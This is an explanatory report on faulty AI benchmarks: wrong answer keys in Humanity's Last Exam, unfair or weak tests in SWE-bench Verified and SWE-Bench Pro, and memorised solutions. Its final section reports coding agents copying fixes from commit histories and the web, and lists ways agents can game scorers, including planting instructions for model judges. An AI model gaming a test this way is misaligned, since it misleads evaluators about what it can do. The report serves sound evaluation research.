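The most thorough audit so far is *HLE-Verified* (2026), in which Zhai, Wang and colleagues checked all 2,500 questions in two stages. The whole team works for Alibaba, some in the group that develops its Qwen models.

In the first stage, outside specialists judged the question, the answer and the worked solution separately. Several models also attempted each question eight times, to show where their answers differed from the answer key. Alibaba's own experts then reviewed both kinds of evidence. They accepted a question unchanged only when they had positive reason to think it was sound, and 668 questions passed.

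The second stage was for flawed questions that looked repairable. Two expert teams independently proposed corrections, models suggested others, and Alibaba's experts chose or combined them. The rule was to change each question as little as possible and keep it testing the same thing. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 stayed "uncertain", with a note on what kind of specialist might resolve each one.

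More than 668 of the 2,500 questions were usable. Zhai and colleagues attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science. Engineering, the humanities and the other subjects make up 22% of the exam, and questions in those subjects that failed the strict first stage were mostly classed as uncertain. Many of the 1,143 revisions changed only the worked solution, which does not affect scores.

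The table shows how the revisions affected accuracy on questions without images. "Revised items" means only those whose question or answer key changed.

| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, revised | Revised items, original | Revised items, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
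| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Zhai and colleagues report gains of 7 to 10 percentage points on average, though DeepSeek's gain in the table is larger. The revision breaks one tie but otherwise leaves the order of the models unchanged.

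The share of the exam that had a scoring fault can be worked out from these figures. If scores changed only on the revised items, the gain on the whole exam equals the gain on those items times their share of the exam. GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points overall and 38.04 on the revised items, and 9.95/38.04 is 26%. Four of the other six models also give 26%, and the other two give 24% and 29%. So the team changed the question or key of roughly a quarter of the items, not counting any errors that remain among the uncertain ones. The organisers' estimate of 15.4% now looks low, although some of the changes may have been to notation that would not have affected any model's answer.

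A model developer has an interest in showing that a hard benchmark underrates models. The table shows no sign that the team favoured its own model, since Qwen3-Max gained slightly less than average. The reporting is careless in places. Some gains in the text differ from those in the table, and Qwen3-Max and Claude Opus 4.5 have the same original scores in both columns, which could be a copying error. Models also helped to propose the corrections, which may have biased some new answer keys towards answers that models tend to give. The team has published the revised questions with a record of each change, so others can check them.

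Wrong answer keys also made models look more overconfident than they were, because confident correct answers were counted as errors. At its release, the exam attracted attention partly because models gave wrong answers with great confidence. GPT-5.2's calibration error, the mismatch between its stated confidence and actual accuracy, fell from 63 to 28 on the revised items and from 45 to 36 over the whole exam.

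### Why a filter for hard questions collects wrong keys

The rule that models had to fail a question was meant to keep the exam difficult. It also favoured questions with wrong answer keys, because a model is nearly always marked wrong on those, however easy they are.

Suppose that 5% of submitted questions have a wrong key, and that the models fail all of them. Suppose they also fail 10% of the sound questions. Out of 1,000 submissions, 50 have wrong keys and all 50 pass the filter. Of the 950 sound ones, 95 pass. The filter has kept 145 questions, and 50 of them, or about 34%, are wrong. In general, if *e* is the share of submissions with wrong keys and *h* is the share of sound questions that the models fail,

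$$\text{share wrong after filtering} = \frac{e}{e + (1-e)\,h}$$

The better the models, the worse this gets, as the following figures for *e* = 5% show.

| Sound questions the models fail | Wrong keys among the questions kept |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 20% | 21% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 5% | 51% |
| 2% | 72% |

Contributors who write a wrong answer key for only one question in twenty can therefore produce an exam in which most of the answer keys are wrong, if the filtering models are strong enough. The formula slightly overstates the problem, because a model sometimes makes the same mistake as the author, and the question is then removed as too easy.

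Ordinary review isn't strong enough to offset the filter's effect. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of wrong keys and never reject a sound question. Without the filter, about 2% of the remaining keys would be wrong. With it, 20 questions with wrong keys remain beside 95 sound ones, so 17% are wrong. If reviewers spend only a few minutes on each question and catch 20% of wrong keys, the share rises to 30%.

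Humanity's Last Exam tested about 70,000 attempted submissions against models and sent the roughly 13,000 that defeated them, or 19%, to reviewers. If 5% of the attempts had wrong answer keys and all of those defeated the models, 27% of the questions that reached the reviewers were wrong. The 5% is an assumption, since the true rate is unknown, and one question may account for several attempts. Repeated attempts could also raise the share of flawed questions. An author whose question proves too easy can reword it and try again, and a rewording that accidentally makes the question ambiguous has a good chance of defeating the models.

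The HLE-Verified scores provide a partial test. If the filter let in ordinary questions because their keys were wrong, those questions should be easier than the rest once the keys are corrected. The scores mostly fit this prediction. Grok 4.1 Fast scored 43% on the revised items and about 24% on the rest, calculated from the table. GPT-5.2 scored 52% and about 40%. Only Gemini 3 Pro scored almost the same on both. However, the pattern could also arise because the rest include the uncertain questions, some of which must still have wrong keys, or because models helped make the corrections.

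Filtering out questions that models can already answer can be reasonable, since an exam full of them would be useless. But the questions that remain need much more checking than a random sample of submissions would. Humanity's First Exam used a milder filter and still lost nearly half of its remaining question families in its final audit.

The announcement of FrontierMath describes no such filter, so this can't be the explanation there. But the difficulty of the problems did help to hide the errors. A model that solves 2% of sound problems will disagree with almost every answer key, so its disagreement is almost no evidence that a key is wrong. If 42% of keys are wrong, disagreement from this model raises the probability that a given key is wrong from 42% to 42.5%, while disagreement from a model that solves 87% of sound problems raises it to 85%. The errors in FrontierMath became much easier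 to find once models could do the mathematics.

### Too few reviewers, or too little time?

Very few people can check a research-level problem, and even an eminent mathematician is little use as a reviewer outside his own branch. Timothy Gowers, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, looked at some FrontierMath problems before the launch. He said that none were really in his area and that he had no idea how to solve them. In HLE-Verified, 689 questions remained uncertain because neither the outside teams nor Alibaba's own experts could settle them, which also suggests that few people are qualified to check such problems.

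For Humanity's Last Exam, time seems to have mattered more than qualifications. The reviewers had graduate degrees but only a few minutes per question. The auditors were students, but they had to solve each question in full, and they found errors that the reviewers had missed. The organisers could probably have afforded more checking of this kind. Having two experts each spend an hour on every one of the 2,500 questions, at the nearly $100 an hour that the GPQA team paid, would have cost about $500,000, which is what the organisers set aside for prizes.

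GPQA's expert validators also had little time, but they had to answer each question themselves, and few of the Diamond questions later proved doubtful. The two exams differ in too many ways to credit the procedure alone. Still, experts test the answer key when they answer a question themselves, and they learn almost nothing about it by checking whether the question follows the guidelines.

More time wouldn't necessarily have prevented FrontierMath's errors. Its reviewers were supposed to verify correctness, but they missed most of the errors. Verifying could mean anything from reading the author's solution to solving the problem from scratch, and when a problem takes days to solve, reviewers must be strongly tempted to just read the solution.

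The rewards in Humanity's Last Exam also favoured flawed questions. Money and co-authorship went to people whose questions the models got wrong and the reviewers approved. A question with a wrong answer key was more likely to pass the model test, because a model that answered correctly would be marked wrong, and reviewers who spent three to five minutes on it could easily miss the error. This could happen even with honest contributors. If someone submitted twenty hasty questions, the ones with mistakes would be especially likely to pass the model test. The organisers' first audit treated submissions from contributors with low acceptance rates as a warning sign, which is some evidence of carelessness. The later bounty rewarded people for finding errors, but by then the questions were public and developers were already reporting scores on them.

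### Assumptions that authors cannot see

Another explanation is that authors can't see what they have taken for granted. Tu and colleagues suspected this of the mismatched items in ScienceAgentBench, and one of the corrected questions in HLE-Verified looks like a good example. It concerned speculative decoding, a way of speeding up a language model. A cheap "draft" model proposes the next word, and the main model accepts it with a probability that depends on how likely each model thought the word was:

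$$r = \min\left(1, \frac{P_{\text{main}}}{P_{\text{draft}}}\right)$$

The question asked how often the main model would accept the proposals if the same model were used for both parts. The two probabilities are then equal, so the answer is exactly 1. According to the original key, the answer was less than 1 because graphics chips run the two parts with different routines, so the results differ slightly. Someone who had built such a system might well think of this first, but the question was about the algorithm and didn't mention hardware.

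An author who rereads a question with missing context will supply it again without noticing. A reviewer who reads the author's solution before attempting the question is likely to pick up the same context from it, and then find the answer key reasonable. This would explain how several reviewers could approve the same wrong answer, and why their errors would be far from independent.

Unstated assumptions are unlikely to be the main cause, judging by the faults that Zhai and colleagues recorded. Such assumptions would mainly have led to ambiguous or incomplete answers, but most of the answer faults were simply incorrect answers, from about 70% in chemistry to 97% in biology and medicine. Two examples look like ordinary mistakes. In one, the author had placed the damage behind a paralysis of the eye muscles in the wrong part of the brainstem. In the other, a general formula in geometry failed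 when the auditors tried small cases.

The labels leave room for doubt because they record what was wrong but not why. The speculative decoding question is also counted as an incorrect answer. The paper reports that "information missing" was the most common fault in the worked solutions for mathematics and biology. This would support the idea of hidden assumptions, but the paper uses the same code for steps that contradict established facts.

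A second expert can catch both kinds of error by writing down an answer before seeing the author's. The two answers will differ if the author made an ordinary slip. They will often differ if the author relied on a hidden assumption, unless the second expert works in the same subfield and shares it.

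## Why did coding benchmarks that people had checked still grade wrongly?

The software tests that score a coding task are much harder to check than the key to an exam question. A second expert can check the key against their own answer, but a reviewer of the tests has to imagine the correct programs that they might reject and the wrong ones that they might accept. The programmers who wrote most of the tests in the best-known coding benchmarks also wrote them for a purpose other than scoring benchmark tasks.

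### How a resolved issue becomes a task

GitHub is a website where programmers develop software together. Users open "issues" to report bugs or ask for features. Programmers propose changes to the code in "pull requests", and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge them. To build SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept merged pull requests that resolved an issue, changed the project's test files, and made at least one failing test pass. This left 2,294 tasks.

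The model is given the issue and the old code, but not the tests. Its patch (a set of edits to the code) must pass those tests without breaking others that already passed.

This method takes little work and gives realistic tasks, because nobody has to invent a question or an answer key. But the tests come from the same pull request as the fix, and their author only had to confirm that this one fix worked. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine learning library. A user had noticed that a function ignored its `copy` setting and asked whether they were missing something. The test requires the function to warn that the setting is obsolete, in an exact wording that includes two version numbers. The developers settled on that wording in the pull request discussion, which the model can't read, so a model that just makes the setting work fails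 the test.

### The 2024 review

OpenAI and the SWE-bench team tried to remove such tasks by having 93 developers with Python experience check 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. OpenAI's engineers first labelled 50 tasks carefully, and each developer had to pass an entry test based on those. The developers didn't necessarily know the projects they were reviewing, but they had time to study the code.

The developers mainly judged whether each task's issue was too vague to be a fair test and whether its tests would reject valid solutions. They rated each question from 0 to 3, where 0 and 1 meant at most a minor problem and 2 and 3 meant that the task should be removed. They also estimated how long the fix would take, and could report any other serious problem in their own words. Three developers labelled each task and the most severe label counted, so any one of them could have the task removed.

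The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks as too vague and 61.1% for unfair tests. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks. To make the 500-task SWE-bench Verified, it kept as many of the remaining longer tasks as it could and chose the others at random. GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so easier tasks don't fully explain the increase.

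OpenAI expected this strict rule to remove some sound tasks. The rule also let some flawed tasks through, probably because so many were flawed to begin with. If 60% were flawed, and each reviewer caught 60% of flaws and wrongly flagged 10% of sound items, as in the earlier example, three reviewers would pass 33% of the tasks, close to the 31.7% that passed in practice. About 12% of the tasks they passed would still be flawed. If only 10% of the tasks had been flawed at the start, that share would be just under 1%.

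Neither of the main questions covered whether the tests would accept a wrong solution. A developer who noticed this problem could mention it only in the free-text box.

### What engineers found in 138 unsolved problems

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the remaining failures were caused by the models' limitations or by flaws in the benchmark. Its audit covered 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team rechecked every problem that any of them flagged.

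| Fault | Share of the 138 | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which require implementation details that the description doesn't specify | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests, which check behaviour that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

One narrow test comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code and can draw diagrams of it. The issue is a request for the diagrams to show type hints, which are programmers' notes on what kind of value a variable should hold. The programmer who made the original fix put some of the new code in a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name, although the name doesn't appear in the issue. If a model solves the problem with a differently named function, the tests stop with an import error before checking any diagrams.

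An example of a wide test comes from sympy, an algebra library. Its function `nthroot_mod` looks for solutions to

$$x^n \equiv a \pmod p$$

According to the issue, the function misses the solution *x* = 0 when *a* is divisible by *p*, as it is for *a* = 289 and *p* = 17. But the original pull request fixed three problems with the function, including its lack of support for composite values of *p*. The tests cover all three problems, while the task describes only one. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described problem correctly but failed the tests for the other two. This kind of mismatch may be fairly common. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) cites PAIChecker, an automated checker that found mismatches between pull requests and their issues in 13.6% of SWE-bench Verified.

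The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the 500, but the true share could be higher because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. Few of those 362 are likely to have tests that reject every correct fix, since o3 usually passed them, but many could have tests that accept wrong fixes. At least 75 of the 82 faulty problems, those with narrow or wide tests, tend to reject correct solutions, so these faults made models look worse than they were.

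Eight months earlier, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), a report for Epoch AI, had estimated that only 5–10% of the tasks were faulty. Brand and Denain examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five leading systems had solved, and judged 14 of them invalid. At that rate, about 6% of the whole benchmark is faulty if all the faulty tasks are among the unsolved ones, and about 10% if tasks that only one or two systems solved are just as likely to be faulty. They judged strictly and intended the result as an upper bound, but OpenAI's minimum is well above it.

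Sampling chance doesn't easily explain the gap. With 14 invalid tasks out of 40, the 95% interval runs from 22% to 50%, and OpenAI found 59.4% in a pool of somewhat easier tasks. The gap more likely arose because OpenAI had at least six people review each problem, and any one of them could send it to a second team. That process is more likely to catch flaws that one or two readers would miss. The two groups may also have disagreed about how much a programmer should be able to infer from the surrounding code.

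### When a model already knows the fix

A model can pass an unfair test much more easily if it has memorized the original fix, for example by naming its function `get_annotation`. OpenAI found that its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests required a new parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that this parameter may have been added around Django 4.1, and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

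OpenAI then looked for contamination more systematically. It gave GPT-5 each task's description, fix and tests, and had it prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview over 15 turns to find out what they had memorized. Another model graded the responses, a further one checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away, and people reviewed the strongest cases that OpenAI published. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the code word for word. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash Preview produced details of the task's text and fix, including the line numbers.

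The experiment shows that the models had seen some of the solutions, but it doesn't show how many points this added to their scores. A model that hadn't seen the solutions could score at most 83.6% if it failed all 82 faulty problems, and the best score was already 80.9%. Further gains would have been hard to interpret. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

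### Tests that accept wrong fixes

The 2024 review and the February audit concentrated on tests that reject correct patches. Academic researchers had meanwhile been looking for tests that accept incorrect ones.

SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) took the patches from three coding tools that had passed SWE-bench Verified and ran all of each project's tests on them. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed. The researchers then used a language model to write tests that would reveal differences in behaviour between a patch and the original fix, and found differences for 29.6% of the patches. Different behaviour isn't always wrong, so they examined 77 of these patches by hand and found that 22 were certainly incorrect. They estimate that about 11% of passing patches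 were wrong, which raised the tools' scores by about six percentage points.

One of the wrong patches was for sympy, which in a certain mode rejected ordinary points because it misidentified their coordinates as imaginary. The tool's patch turned off the check for imaginary coordinates in that mode. Sympy then accepted ordinary points, but it also accepted points with imaginary coordinates, which it is supposed to reject and which the tests did not include.

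In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a model write additional tests and confirmed by hand that the existing tests were insufficient for 26 of the 500 tasks. They also found errors in the software that reads the test results. In one Django task, it had recorded a programmer's remark, "Regression for #9362", as the name of a test. Errors like this affected the lists of required tests in 54.2% of the tasks. After correcting the software, the researchers identified 79 wrong patches that the benchmark had marked as passing.

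*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a later project with the same first author, searched more aggressively for gaps in the tests. The team first had GPT-5 write tests for code that the original fix affected but the existing tests never ran. They then had it write subtly wrong patches that still passed, and new tests to catch them. Thirty leading systems had produced 11,041 patches that passed SWE-bench Verified. The new tests rejected 2,184 of these (19.8%), including at least one in 251 of the 500 tasks. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

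Some of these rejections may be mistaken, because a test written by a model can be as unfair as one written by a programmer. The researchers inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks, found that those for 53 tasks required details specific to the original fix, and corrected them before reporting the results. If those 53 tasks are left out, the tests reject 15.2% of the patches. The project's main example, a Django task about passing a database password to another program, is also debatable. The new test uses a password that isn't text, such as a whole number, and 25 patches fail because they don't convert it to text first. The original fix did convert it, but the issue, as the paper summarises it, doesn't mention such passwords, so a strict auditor might call the test too wide.

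Accepting wrong patches raises a score and rejecting correct ones lowers it, so the errors partly cancel out, which can make the score look more reliable than it is. Suppose a model passes 400 of the 500 tasks, for a score of 80%. If 11% of those passes are wrong, it has solved only 356 of them. If the tests also rejected correct patches from the model for all 82 problems that OpenAI found faulty, it has solved 438. Its true success rate could be anywhere from 71% to 88%.

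### What SWE-Bench Pro did differently

Scale AI released *SWE-Bench Pro* in September 2025 (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025). It has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, and 731 of the tasks are public. The tasks are larger than those in SWE-bench Verified, with original fixes that average 107 lines across about four files. To reduce contamination, Scale AI took the public tasks from projects whose licences discourage companies from training on their code. When OpenAI searched for memorised solutions, it found fewer and milder cases in SWE-Bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

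The designers knew about narrow tests and tried to prevent the problem by adding information. People rewrote each issue and added a list of requirements, based partly on what the tests check. For example, if a test checks for a particular error message, the requirements should give its exact wording. Where necessary, an interface section also lists the names of the functions and classes that the tests use, which would have solved the `get_annotation` problem. Reviewers removed tests that were irrelevant to the task or too broad.

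GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the tasks with these additions and 8.4% without them, while Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% with them and 8.2% without. Deng and colleagues attribute the difference to tests that reject valid solutions when models lack the extra details. That probably explains a large part of it, but detailed requirements also make the programming itself easier, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

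Adding requirements also created new ways for a task to go wrong. Their writers had to identify every unstated requirement in the tests, without copying out the solution or contradicting the tests. In one task from Open Library, an online book catalogue, the description asked for a single space where the hidden test required two, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

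### The July 2026 audit

The best score on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI then audited this benchmark as well. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI reviewed the flagged tasks in two ways.

In the first, AI agents investigated each task several times. They could run the tests and read the rest of the project's code, which helped them tell a missing requirement from one that a programmer could have worked out. A researcher read their summaries and made the final decision, judging 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, to be broken.

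In the second, five software engineers per task formed an opinion from the description, the tests and the original fix before they saw the automated analysis. They judged 249 tasks (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI's headline figure of about 30% lies between the two results.

The engineers and the agents differed most on tests that check too little. The engineers most often chose this label for 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, while the agents' process chose it for 4.1%, or about 30. The agents arguably had less evidence of this fault, because a test that accepts an incomplete solution produces an ordinary pass, whereas one that rejects correct solutions produces failed attempts to investigate. To notice the problem, somebody has to compare the tests with everything the task asks for and identify what they don't check. The engineers were also more likely to give a task several labels,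 so they may have recorded weak tests in tasks where the agents stopped at a different fault. OpenAI reports that the two groups' labels overlapped in 74% of cases, but this measures agreement on the type of fault, not on whether the task was broken.

The engineers' total is hard to reconcile with another of OpenAI's statements. They reviewed 286 tasks and judged 249 broken, which leaves 37. But OpenAI also states that "not broken" was never the engineers' most common label for a flagged task. If "flagged" refers to all 286 tasks, at least three of the five engineers must have found a fault in each one, including the other 37, because three "not broken" labels would have made that the most common label. OpenAI might have excluded the 37 because their faults were minor or because the further review of disagreements overruled the engineers. On that reading, a majority vote would have counted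 all 286 tasks, or 39% of the benchmark, as broken.

"Flagged" could also refer only to the 200 tasks that the agents' process judged broken. In that case, the engineers probably agreed about all 200, added 49 and considered the other 37 sound. This reading fits the context better because the statement comes from a comparison of the two groups' labels, but OpenAI doesn't explain the difference.

Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed. If only 5% of those are broken, each estimate would rise by three percentage points.

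Excluding the 69 tasks with weak tests, the engineers found about 180 tasks, or 25% of the benchmark, where a correct solution was likely to fail. A model that failed all of these could score at most 75%, so the best model, which scored 80.3%, must have passed some of them. Models can sometimes guess an unstated requirement, and some had copied fixes from the projects' commit histories. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark in June because of this copying. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro less than five months after making it, and called for new benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models.

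### Other estimates for SWE-Bench Pro

Other groups have also found many faults, though they don't agree on how many. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* reports an audit by Datacurve, which makes DeepSWE, a competitor to SWE-Bench Pro. Datacurve had ten model configurations attempt 30 random tasks from each benchmark three times, and used a model to judge which patches worked. By this measure, SWE-Bench Pro rejected 24% of correct patches and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones, while DeepSWE rejected 1.1% and accepted 0.3%.

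Datacurve had an obvious interest in this result, and a later audit found far more wrong patches among those that DeepSWE accepts. *TestJack* (2026) describes an automated search for evidence that a passing patch is wrong. The search rejected 7.6% of the passing patches on SWE-bench Verified, 29.2% on SWE-Bench Pro and 43.5% on DeepSWE. These are percentages of passing patches, whereas Datacurve's are percentages of wrong ones, but that difference can't explain so large a gap. The gap may be partly due to vague tasks, which leave room for argument about what counts as wrong. Unclear task descriptions were the main reason that TestJack's full search and a cheaper version of it disagreed.

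*SWEPatchTest* (2026) used a language model to score the tests in SWE-Bench Pro from 0 to 100, in order to select tasks with good tests. Only 461 of the 731 tasks reached the required score of 80. The other 37% aren't necessarily broken, because the score also reflects how thorough the tests are.

### Scale AI's repaired version

Scale AI came closest to replying in October 2026. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a revision in which Scale AI and another company, Reflection AI, repaired 391 of the 731 public tasks and discarded 89.

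| Main defect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instruction never states | 119 | 22 |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Instruction gives away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 |
| Fault in the grading software or environment | 228 | 19 |
| Miscellaneous | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 391 | 89 |

The 480 affected tasks are 66% of the benchmark, but not all of them were necessarily graded wrongly. Many repairs only changed which tests the grading software runs, for example by limiting it to the relevant part of a project so that it wouldn't run out of memory. The first four rows, which cover the kinds of fault that OpenAI looked for, add up to 212 tasks. This is 29% of the benchmark, almost the same as OpenAI's estimate.

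Automated audits flagged tasks in several rounds. In the last round, 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing 200 flagged tasks, or about two hours per task. They rejected the flags on 45 tasks, most often because a supposed leak of the solution wasn't a leak.

If a test checked behaviour that the instruction didn't mention, the engineers added that behaviour to the instruction, but not how the original programmer had implemented it. They didn't change tests to match instructions. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the original fix, then wrote a solution from the edited instruction. The repair counted only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

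One repaired task comes from vuls, a security scanner. The instruction was to use the name of an application's folder if the program couldn't read the application's name. Agents followed it, and their code reported "Sample.app", but the test required "Sample" because the original programmer had also removed the ".app" ending. No system had solved this task before the repair, but all five that attempted it with the new wording succeeded.

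On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4%, and at least one system solved every task. Dan and colleagues conclude that the tasks are solvable and correctly graded. The scores are good evidence that correct solutions can now pass, but much weaker evidence that wrong ones fail. The engineers found only 34 tasks whose tests checked too little, while OpenAI's engineers had found about 69 among the 286 they reviewed. In one of the 34, a function for reading stored data could return "false" every time and still pass. The engineers discarded nearly all 34 and wrote no new tests for them. When the SWE-ABS team strengthened the tests for 150 tasks from the original SWE-Bench Pro, scores fell by an average of 16.5 points. Some of Opus 5's 638 passing patches may therefore be incomplete. The original fixes are also still public, so models may have memorised them.

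### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

A patch that does what the issue asks may still not meet the project's standards. *SWE-Gate* (2026) collects requirements that maintainers raised while reviewing pull requests and turns them into separate tests. In one case from Pydantic, a data-checking library, a patch could add the requested feature and still fail a compatibility requirement from the review. Many patches that passed the ordinary tests failed the separate ones.

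For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches. Five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, had written the patches, and nearly all had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written a patch. For each one, they decided whether they would merge it and, if not, whether the main reason was that it didn't solve the problem, broke other code or was poorly written.

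The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which their projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. The benchmark's scores were on average 24 percentage points higher than the adjusted acceptance rates.

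The tests weren't necessarily wrong about all of those patches, because some were rejected for style, which SWE-bench doesn't claim to measure. A human contributor would get comments and a chance to revise, while each model had a single attempt. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Still, the results show that a score of 60% on SWE-bench Verified doesn't mean a model can produce an acceptable fix for 60% of real issues.

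METR's maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and disagreed with the tests on only one issue. More disagreement might be expected if, as OpenAI's audit found, 16% of the benchmark's tasks unfairly reject correct patches. But the sample is small, and its 95% interval, from under 1% to 18%, includes OpenAI's figure. The two reviews also used different standards. OpenAI's engineers checked whether a test could reject a patch that worked, while METR's maintainers decided whether they would merge the patch, and they turned down almost a third of the fixes that their own projects had already accepted.

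## How are exploits in benchmarks found?

An exploit lets a model get a high score without doing the task, for example by copying the answer or altering the result that the scorer reads. This can happen even when the scorer works well on honest attempts. Many of the faults in SWE-Bench Pro instead caused honest attempts to get the wrong mark. Dan and colleagues treated the two problems separately when they repaired the benchmark, since rewording a task's instruction does not stop an agent from downloading the solution.

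CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US government's NIST, distinguishes solution contamination from grader gaming. In solution contamination, an agent finds information during the test that it shouldn't have, such as a published walkthrough. This differs from training data contamination, which happens before the test. In grader gaming, the agent satisfies the scorer without doing what the task's author wanted. Tests that check too little, like some in SWE-Bench Pro, make this easier.

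In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied past incidents by hand and sorted the underlying flaws into eight classes.

| Flaw | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Poor isolation | The agent and the scorer share an environment, so the agent's changes can affect the scoring |
| Answers within reach | The agent can find the reference solution in its files or online |
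| Running the agent's input | The scorer runs text or code from the agent as part of its own program |
| Open to instructions | A model judge may obey instructions that the agent put in its response |
| Weak text matching | A response earns the mark by containing the right words, whatever else it contains |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | The scoring code skips a check or treats an error as a pass |
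| Trust in the agent's output | The scorer reads a result that the agent could have written itself |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has more access than the task requires |

Some of these flaws do little harm alone. Internet access, for example, helps an agent cheat only if there is something useful online.

### Reading transcripts

A transcript lists every command an agent ran and every response it received, so a reader can see how it reached its answer. A surprisingly high score is a good reason to read one. IQuest-Coder-V1 had a reported score of 81.4% on SWE-bench. The benchmark's environments included each project's commit history, the record of all changes to its code, which contained the later change that fixed the bug the model was asked to fix. According to Wang and colleagues, the model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from this history. Without those answers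 its score would have been about 61%, though it might have solved some of those tasks without copying. SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed the later changes. They also host transcripts of leaderboard submissions, which allowed other people to check how much the loophole had affected the results, as CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* points out.

SWE-Bench Pro had the same flaw. VentureBeat reports that in its audit, Datacurve labeled agents "CHEATED" if they had read the answer in the commit history instead of solving the problem.

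Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE because of this copying, and its ranking of coding agents changed. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73. But this doesn't show how much Opus had gained by copying. Codex had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro and at least 64 on the other tests, and replacing a 31 with a 64 in an average of three benchmarks adds 11 points, which equals Codex's rise. DeepSWE has different tasks, and GPT-5.5 may be better at them.

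Running the same tasks with and without access to the answers gives a better estimate. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, describes such an experiment at Cursor, a company that makes coding tools and its own coding model, Composer. A model reviewed the transcripts of 731 attempts at SWE-Bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 on its "max" setting. The reviewing model judged that Opus had retrieved the fix rather than worked it out in 63% of the successful attempts. Opus usually found the fix on the public web and less often in the commit history. When Cursor blocked both, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Composer 2.5's fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

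The 63% figure makes the effect on the score look larger than it was. It corresponds to about 55% of all the tasks, but the score fell by only 14 points, so Opus could probably have solved about three quarters of those tasks without looking up the fix. Similarly, Dan and colleagues found that with GitHub blocked, a leading model still passed 237 (68%) of the 351 tasks it had passed after copying solutions from GitHub. Blocking the web can also remove documentation that a model could legitimately use, so even the 14 points may slightly overstate what Opus gained by copying.

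Evaluators differ in what they block. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes a setup that hides the commit history and blocks GitHub's addresses, and warns that this may not be enough. Dan and colleagues block every network connection except the one to the model under test. When they left the network open, Claude Opus 5 downloaded the task's own project in 25 of 642 runs.

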